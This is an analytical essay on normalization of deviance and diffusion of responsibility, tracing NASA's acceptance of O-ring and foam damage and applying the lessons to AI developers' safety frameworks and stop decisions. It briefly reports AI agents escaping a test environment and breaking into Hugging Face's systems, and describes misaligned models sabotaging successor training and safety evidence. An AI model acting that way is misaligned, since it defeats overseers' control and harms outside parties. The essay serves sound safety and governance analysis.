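# Normalization of Deviance and Diffusion of Responsibility in AI Development

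## The two ideas and how AI developers make decisions

Normalization of deviance, a concept from the sociology of accidents, is the process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its own safety expectations as acceptable because earlier departures ended without disaster. Diffusion of responsibility is a person's weaker sense of duty to act when others could act too. This concept comes from social psychology, where researchers wanted to know why witnesses to an emergency so often fail to help.

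A warehouse fire door can illustrate both ideas. The rule is that the door stays shut. During a hot week in June, somebody props it open with a crate, and the crew feels a little uneasy. No fire breaks out. The crate is back in July, and by September a new employee who closes the door has to explain himself. This is normalization of deviance, in which the crew breaks the rule routinely and, as far as any of them can tell, runs no risk.

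Suppose instead that everyone who walks past the open door knows it should be shut, and knows why. Forty people pass it in a day, but nobody moves the crate because each assumes that the shift supervisor has noticed or that someone else has reported it. This is diffusion of responsibility. The crew sees the danger but leaves it to somebody else, whereas the crew in the first warehouse has stopped seeing it. A fire would spread just as fast in either warehouse. The two problems can also occur together. If nobody moves the crate and the summer passes without a fire, the open door starts to seem safer, and people's unease tends to fade.

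Neither idea is the explanation most people reach for after a disaster. The familiar one is amoral calculation: the manager knows the rule and the danger, reckons that an open door saves money on cooling and that inspectors rarely call, and leaves it open. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term normalization of deviance, expected to find exactly this when she began studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* she recalls that the official report had seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind." Then she read the commission's records in the National Archives. She concluded that the commissioners had not understood the language in which a NASA manager was answering them, and so had not understood how he and his colleagues reached their decisions. NASA had a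 clear procedure for deciding, and it followed that procedure. (Not every scholar accepts her reading.)

The three explanations can be told apart by imagining how the people involved would answer if asked privately, the day before, whether the thing is dangerous. People who have normalized the danger would sincerely say no. People among whom responsibility has diffused would say yes, but add that someone else must be dealing with it. An amoral calculator would also know it is dangerous, but think the gain is worth it. A real organization may well contain all three sorts of people at once, but the distinction still has practical consequences. The threat of a fine may deter a calculator, but it has little effect on a person who does not believe he is breaking a rule, and it does not settle which of forty passers-by should move the crate.

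### The question for AI

Could careful people build or release a dangerously misaligned AI system even though they knew of the risk? An AI system is misaligned when it acts in ways or pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and does not reliably accept their corrections.

Only some misaligned systems are dangerous, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, describes one kind. These are systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic expects this description to fit mainly systems used inside AI companies, where they would have the opportunity to interfere with the training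 of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

"Knew of the risk" is ambiguous. An organization can know of an anomaly, an observation that should not occur according to the design, without anyone there believing it is dangerous. NASA's engineers, for example, recorded damage to the shuttle's seals over several years and kept judging it acceptable. In a case of diffusion of responsibility, several people do believe there is a danger. These are different failures, but either would answer the question. The word "careful" also matters, because if the people in charge did not care about safety, amoral calculation would explain the outcome.

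Barkett, Graham and colleagues applied Vaughan's framework at length to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026). They knew of no earlier sustained attempt. They list four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy (the way division of labor and hierarchy keep information about risk from decision-makers) and the erosion of independent oversight. They illustrate these with *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they argue that all four now operate at once in the AI laboratories.

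Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can show how normalization works but not how often it ends badly, because they chose cases that had been thoroughly investigated, and all of them ended in disaster. For AI, they claim only that the public evidence is consistent with normalization, and they grant that much of it is also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They largely leave aside diffusion of responsibility. Judging whether either process is at work in an AI company requires knowing what these companies have promised, how they test their models and who has the authority to stop.

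### Safety frameworks, evaluations and system cards

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out the safeguards it will put in place for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These policies all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks and the developer must add new safeguards.

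OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows in detail how this works. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For example, a High model could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development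 until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

Companies wrote these policies for themselves, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary. Legislation now covers part of what they address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

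A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and developers use it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. They generally want to know the worst, so OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse a dangerous request, and gives them the best supporting software it has. It distinguishes two kinds of evaluation:

- Scalable evaluations are automated. OpenAI fixes in advance a score that indicates that the model may have reached a threshold.
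- Deep dives are slower checks on those results, such as laboratory studies, tests by outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behavior out of the model.

Even a well-run evaluation leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-deployment behavioral evaluations had not captured these failures. When Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automated AI research, it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective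 than we would like." People who apply a capability threshold often have to decide what the evidence amounts to, so their standard has more room to shift unnoticed than that of an engineer checking a seal against a drawing.

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report how it tested the model, what it found and what safeguards it added. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that these reports go further than system cards because in them Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk and gives its reasons for continuing development and deployment.

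### Where a developer can stop, and who decides

A developer has at least five chances to stop. It can decline to start a training run (the long computation that produces or improves a model) or halt one that is under way. It can withhold the model from its own staff, who would otherwise use it for coding and research. It can also stop a test that is going wrong or decide against public release. These decisions do not come in a strict order, since testing goes on throughout and employees may be using one version of a model while another is still in training.

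Public release has the clearest procedure. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the evaluation results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI confirmed this division of roles in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

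OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. In OpenAI's own wording, the group cannot "filibuster." Leadership is therefore clearly responsible for the final decision, which counts against any simple account of diffused responsibility. But leadership depends on reports from other people, who change roles or leave. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a reorganization in a year in which, by Business Insider's count, twelve executives had left the company.

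Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, committed the company to keeping that post. Under that generation of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had stayed below a threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and describes the governance commitments in the current version, 3.4, as similar to the earlier ones.

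According to GovAI, Anthropic needs the approval of both its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if it bases a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, which is roughly the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The trust is a body of outside trustees who can choose some of the directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it has a say over who conducts the review. Anthropic states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it, which leaves that decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

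Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a written argument that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. In a February post, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the "appropriate corporate governance body" must review and approve the safety case before general release. In a September post, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the approach to large-scale internal use of models with advanced skill in machine-learning research, and committed to deciding explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and has a section on governance and accountability. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, new, lower thresholds now trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

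The lines of authority are harder to follow before release. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It records a justification, which draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The failures of the model for long tasks became known only once staff were using it. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring.

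Decisions to hold back training can come from the company as a whole. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI explained its reasons at some length but did not identify the person or body that made the decision.

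Once a run has started, the choice can fall to whoever is on call. In the system that OpenAI described in the same announcement, software monitors the model's activity and sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is sensible because doubt leads to a pause. The system also makes three teams jointly responsible for acting within half an hour, a situation close to that of the forty people and the crate, although an explicit instruction and a deadline ought to help a great deal.

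Tests raise the same difficulty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had set out in writing who could approve a release but was still working out who should stop a test. A technical report it published that August describes how its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About two weeks before the break-in, a security tool had picked up unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. One of the remedies OpenAI later set itself was to "clarify decision rights" in such cases, including the right to pause or terminate the activity.

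## How NASA came to accept O-ring and foam damage

In the 1980s, NASA's written rules specified who could stop a launch. Before each shuttle flight, managers and engineers held a series of flight readiness reviews, which began with the contractor and ended at headquarters in Washington. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, later testified that he had ultimate responsibility for the boosters' readiness. The reviewers knew about damage to the booster seals but repeatedly cleared the shuttle to fly. On January 28, 1986, a seal in *Challenger*'s right booster failed. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

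Most of what follows comes from the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission. The commission traced the failure back to tests in 1977.

### The joint and its two seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster's motor was a steel tube in four segments. Crews stacked the segments at the launch site, forming three "field joints" per booster and six per shuttle. At each joint, the lower rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot (the clevis) in the top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint in grooves. Putty filled the space between the rings and the burning fuel.

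The commission's chapter on the cause of the accident explains how the joint was supposed to seal. At ignition, gas pressure would push the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it, and the air would force the primary O-ring into the narrow gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would close the gap in the same way. All this had to happen within a fraction of a second, because the rising pressure also bent the steel and widened the gap. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. A similar pair of O-rings sealed the joint between the motor case and the nozzle, where much of the later damage occurred.

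### From the first tests to the first waiver

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary O-ring, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly. Engineers called this bending "joint rotation". Thiokol reported the result but did not believe it would cause significant problems.

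Engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." In January 1978 he drafted a memo that warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure," and his branch chief, John Miller, signed it. A second memo a year later added that joint rotation could pull the secondary O-ring completely away from the surface it was meant to seal, but the commission found no reply to Miller.

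NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R" in November 1980, meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. But in the same document, the engineers wrote that they did not know whether the backup, a secondary O-ring, would seal if the primary failed after the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After its second flight, STS-2, that November, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring. This kind of damage is called erosion, and no deeper erosion was ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Nobody raised the STS-2 damage at the readiness reviews for the third flight.

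More tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's management that Ray had been right about the backup ring. On December 17 Marshall changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1, which meant that a leak past one O-ring could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Program rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver, a formal exemption from the rule. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. He told the commission that people in the program thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had."

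With the new rating, NASA officially found that the joint had no reliable backup, but several of the people responsible for the joint went on assuming that it usually had one. Glynn Lunney, who had handled the waiver at Johnson Space Center, testified that he still expected the secondary ring to work except when the dimensions of the parts added up badly. Mulloy held much the same view. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical items contained this qualification.

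### One turn of Vaughan's cycle

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated in its decisions about the joint: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging the risk, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch. If the shuttle comes back safely, the flight becomes part of the evidence at the next review.

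The tenth flight, 41-B, and the decision to launch the next flight, 41-C, closely fit this sequence. The commission's appendix on the readiness reviews has the details.

1. **Signal of danger.** 41-B launched on February 3, 1984. Inspectors found erosion 0.040 inch deep in one field joint and 0.039 inch deep in a nozzle joint.
2. **Official acknowledgement.** Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began to track the problem. On March 2 Thiokol briefed O-ring erosion as a "technical issue," and for the first time a readiness review heard about the damage on the second and sixth flights.
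3. **Review.** Thiokol's engineers attributed the erosion to small holes in the putty, which let a jet of hot gas reach the ring. They calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure.
4. **Official acceptance.** The notion of "acceptable" erosion first came up on March 8. At the end of the month, headquarters approved the flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." (The commission dates this meeting to March 27 in one place and March 30 in another.) Headquarters also ordered a formal review of the seals, which did not have to be finished before launch.
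5. **Launch.** 41-C flew on April 6 and returned with 0.034 inch of erosion in a nozzle joint. Mulloy did not mention it at the headquarters review for the next flight.

Thiokol and Marshall did not deliver the results of the formal review until August 1985, after the shuttle had flown eight more times.

The decisive change came in the third step. The design allowed for no erosion, but from March 1984 the engineers were asking whether erosion would stay below 0.090 inch. A calculation and a test supported the new limit, so this was not simple carelessness. But the margin between the worst predicted erosion and the damage a ring had survived in the test was only about 5 percent. Mulloy later described the margin to the commission as a factor of two and a half. He got that figure by comparing the worst field-joint erosion yet seen, 0.053 inch, with another test in which a ring had sealed with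 0.125 inch cut away.

### From "acceptable" erosion to "no anomalies"

The words that managers used at later headquarters reviews show how the standard moved.

| Flight | Deepest erosion of a primary O-ring | Treatment at the next headquarters review |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 in. (field joint) | Not mentioned |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 in. (field joint) | "Acceptable" |
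| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046 in. (nozzle joint) | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 in. (field joint) | "Acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 in. (nozzle joint) | "Closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 in. (nozzle joint) | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 0.075 in. (nozzle joint) | "Within previously accepted experience" |
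| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 in. (nozzle joint) | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

Erosion depth is an imperfect measure of how serious the damage had become. On 51-C, which launched on January 24, 1985, the erosion was shallower than on STS-2, but hot gas had got past the primary ring in two field joints, which engineers call blow-by. The gas left black soot over a 110-degree arc of one joint and heated its secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described blow-by as a race in which the ring erodes while it is still sealing. Headquarters still accepted the risk, partly on the ground of "redundancy," although NASA had officially stopped claiming two years earlier that the joint was redundant.

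On June 25, 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from 51-B and found worse damage. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion. The maximum possible erosion under Thiokol's latest model was 0.070 inch. The secondary ring had held, but it had also eroded, by 0.032 inch. Mulloy called this a significant event "that we certainly did not understand."

Marshall responded with a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, the shuttle could not launch until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the commission that in practice he had to present the latest data at each review and show that the damage was still within past experience. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness briefing.

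Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the model had failed for the nozzle joint, he should at least have suspected the model for the field joint. Mulloy replied that NASA had found a specific cause. Technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and at the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. They now used 200 pounds, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that let in jets of hot gas. The share of flights with damaged nozzle O-rings rose from 12 percent when technicians tested at 50 pounds to 88 percent at 200. Mulloy agreed that the leak test could cause erosion.

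By November 1985, NASA was judging O-ring erosion against past damage instead of against the design. Reviewers heard that the 0.075 inch of erosion on flight 61-A was within previously accepted experience. It was deeper than the erosion on any flight before 51-B, and it looked unremarkable only because the erosion on 51-B had been much worse.

Some engineers never accepted the damage as normal. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in July 1985 that the company might lose a flight. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. In December, however, Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, who had written the internal request, knew the company was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why he had proposed closing it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do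 it." Marshall staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986. Mulloy testified that the closure was an error, but it meant no open constraint came up in *Challenger*'s readiness review.

### Why the effect of cold was hard to see

Cold rubber recovers its shape slowly. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, engineers compressed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, far longer than the joint had to seal. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

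The flight record supported the same conclusion, but the managers who discussed the cold on the eve of the *Challenger* launch compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage. Seven earlier flights had damage in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The damage was scattered across this range, with no obvious trend.

What is missing is the flights on which nothing happened. Nobody could learn whether icy roads cause crashes by studying only the crashes, because they would also need to know how many cars got home safely. All the flights with undamaged field joints had launched at 66°F or above. The commission therefore counted damage on all four of the flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. (One of those twenty was STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

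Seven of the 23 flights with inspected boosters had damage, including all four of the coldest. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have it was about 1 in 250, because only 35 of the 8,855 possible sets of four flights consist entirely of flights with damage.

Cold was linked to O-ring damage only in field joints, the type that failed on *Challenger*. O-rings in nozzle joints eroded on warm days too, and the worst case, on 51-B, occurred at 75°F. A chart of all the O-ring damage would therefore have shown a weaker link with cold.

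Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, later estimated the risk from the data available before the launch. They modeled the chance *p* of damage at temperature *T* with logistic regression, which assumes that log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*. A negative *b* means damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They then used a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. Their estimates were at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F.

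The estimate for 31°F is a long extrapolation, since the coldest earlier flight was at 53°F. (The commission gives the temperature of *Challenger*'s joint as 31°F in one table and about 28°F in another.) A 13 percent risk would also have left a good chance of success. If *Challenger* had returned safely, NASA's experience base would have included a flight at 31°F.

### Managers' and engineers' estimates of failure

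Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that people at NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At odds of 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

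The managers' estimate did not fit the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that NASA more broadly resisted calculating risks this way, and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

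Engineers disagreed with each other about the risk, as well as with managers. For the main engines, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall 1 in 300, and NASA management 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote that managers might have given such a low figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might sincerely have believed it, but he did not claim to know which. The first explanation would be close to amoral calculation, while the second would fit normalization of deviance. The estimate alone is not enough to tell which is right.

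Feynman rejected the reasoning NASA officials used to accept O-ring erosion. The erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the joint to a bridge designed to carry a load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

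Feynman found similar reasoning in the main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack as a failure, but NASA's engine program came to count only a complete fracture, and so treated the cracks as a maintenance problem. This drift did not affect everyone who worked on the shuttle. Independent testers of the flight software tried to break each new version as if they were suspicious customers, and treated any error as very serious. Feynman saw "no process of gradually fooling oneself" there.

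### *Columbia* and the reforms that failed

NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986 and never lost another shuttle to it. The next disaster began with the foam that insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because even light material could damage the tiles and panels that protected the orbiter from the heat of reentry. But debris hit *Columbia* on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles.

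The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. The orbiters kept coming home, technicians repaired the tiles after each landing, and managers gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter, just as the engine program had done with its cracked blades.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank and dented part of a booster. Managers asked for a study instead of classifying this as an in-flight anomaly. The study's deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s, launched on January 16, 2003.

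About 82 seconds after launch, foam from the same area struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the Defense Department to photograph the orbiter in space. They and their colleagues made three attempts to get pictures, and shuttle managers refused or dropped each one. Managers were reassured because orbiters had survived many earlier strikes. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

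The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* accident. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board as saying that NASA's organizational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam." The board blamed, among other things, years of tight resources and schedule pressure, and the habit of treating the still-experimental shuttle as an established transport system.

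NASA had tried to reform itself after 1986, and Boisjoly, for one, was unconvinced early on. Boisjoly, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, argued that neither organization had adequately rethought its approach to risk. Three of the reforms later proved too weak or did not last:

- The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set up the office at headquarters, but safety staff at the space centers still depended for money on the programs they were supposed to check.
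- NASA moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center to headquarters, so that one center's priorities would not dominate. It moved control back to Johnson in 1996, in a decade when it was also cutting costs. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce shrank by about 40 percent.
- NASA reexamined its list of critical parts and drew up a method for ranking them by risk. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, an outside panel, called the method a significant step forward, though it had some concerns. But ranking a part did not oblige anyone to fix it, and the waivers remained. By the time of the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle had 4,222 parts in the two most critical categories, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Nobody had reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

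## How safety standards move when nothing goes wrong

NASA's reviewers had come to judge O-ring damage by comparing it with earlier damage, and they also took the shuttle's safe returns as evidence that the damage did not matter much. The first error is separate from the second, because a reviewer can use the last decision as the standard for the next one without considering the safety record. A reviewer who makes the second error may remember the original limit and have concluded that it was too strict.

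### The moving baseline

Suppose the rules allow 100 units of wear in a part, and reviewers will accept up to 10 percent more if the engineers can explain it. If the reviewers always measure from the original limit, no part flies with more than 110 units. If they measure from whatever they accepted last time, they can accept 121 units at the second review, 133 at the third and 259 at the tenth, without ever approving an increase of more than 10 percent at a single review.

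The steps also grow. At the tenth review, a 10 percent increase is about 24 units, well over twice the first increase. An engineer who left after the first review and returned for the tenth would probably be alarmed, but the people who attended all ten have seen only a series of modest requests.

NASA based its limit for acceptable damage on the worst damage the shuttle had survived. Each time a shuttle returned with worse damage, the limit rose, and later flights with less damage didn't lower it.

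Real organizations do not drift at a steady 10 percent, and a standard can move without getting worse. Engineers often guess the first limit before they have any experience of the system, and some of those limits turn out to be needlessly strict. The justification for each step has to come from something other than the previous step, such as a new test or a better model of how the part fails.

### What a clean record can prove

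If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, and one flight's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians can use this formula to find how large *p* could be before the safe record would be surprising, which by convention means it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, and every crew had come home. If *p* is the risk of losing the crew on each flight, setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the flights alone therefore could not rule out a risk worse than one in nine per flight. The 12 percent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the actual risk.

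A short run of safe flights can't support the low risk figures that managers like to quote. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100 takes 299 safe flights in a row. Supporting NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000. A good record is also quite likely even when the danger is serious. Given the rate at which NASA eventually lost shuttles, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 70 percent.

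An absence of disasters is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the inference "logically invalid." Twenty-four safe flights are evidence against a one-in-five risk of disaster per flight, since a vehicle that dangerous would have had less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. The problem is that people use the same record to argue that the risk is far lower than that.

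There is even less evidence about any particular hazard. Flights on which the seals stayed intact don't show what happens once hot gas has begun to burn one. All seven flights with field-joint damage returned, but by the same calculation, that record is consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 35 percent each time a joint was damaged.

All these limits hold only if *p* stays the same. That was not quite true even for the shuttle, which had never launched in cold like that of January 28, 1986. It is much less likely to be true for AI models, because developers build each new model to do things the last one could not. The new model may also have been trained differently, and users may give it more tools, more access and longer tasks.

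If each model has its own risk, a clean record puts an upper bound only on the combined risk of the models already released, not on the risk of the next one. Suppose a developer releases five models that are too weak to break into a well-defended computer network, and no such network is harmed. This record is no evidence about the safety of a sixth model that does have the skill, because the first five would have been harmless to these networks whatever their inclinations.

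Developers do have one advantage over NASA, because people may use a single model millions of times. From that much use, developers can set a tight upper limit on how often the model causes everyday harms, provided that people keep using it in the same way. But heavy use helps little with estimating harms that require an unusual opportunity. To apply a good record to a new model, a developer has to argue that the two models are alike in the ways that matter, which may be easy for a minor update.

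Barkett and colleagues argue that developers treat an uneventful release as confirmation of both the model and the tests it passed, and that each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. They recommend treating earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and demanding new safety evidence for each more capable generation. They did not measure this pattern inside any company, but experimenters have tested the psychological part of the claim.

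### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) suspected that people count near misses as successes. A sensible organization would treat a near miss as a warning, because something went wrong that could have been terrible, even though nothing terrible happened.

In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to one of three outcomes: the mission succeeded, it failed, or it escaped failure partly by chance. They rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley point out that when nobody holds a manager to account for a near miss, both the manager and the organization lose a chance to learn.

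Their second set of studies examined what people do next. Participants who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than those who did not, even though this information was, in a sense, more evidence of danger.

Dillon and Tinsley found that the participants felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This does not fit well with the explanation that they were reasoning correctly. Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is milder than it looked, so a careful statistician would lower the estimate a little. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from quick association and the probability from deliberate rules, so one can change without the other. If they are right, a risk figure in a company's safety report could stay the same from year to year while its readers grew more comfortable.

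In these experiments, individuals judged invented missions without colleagues and with no budget or career at stake. Some participants were NASA staff, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to students. But the experiments did not follow a working team over several years, which is how long normalization took in the shuttle program.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied this in a later paper, whose abstract Schneier (2015) quotes in his security blog post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger of later hazards and took greater risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so a manager who writes "no damage to the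 mission" at the top of an incident report encourages readers to adopt the first interpretation.

An organization can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor who studied anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. People were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when the agency emphasized safety over its other goals or emphasized the significance of the project. A fall in reports can therefore mean either that fewer near misses occurred or that people reported fewer of them.

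That ambiguity affects some striking evidence about the shuttle. Dillon, Madsen and two colleagues found that the number of anomalies NASA recorded on each mission declined in the years before *Challenger* and again before *Columbia*. They thought NASA had probably come to regard some anomalies as normal and stopped reporting them. This is plausible, especially given what happened with the foam, but a program that fixes its faults would also report fewer of them.

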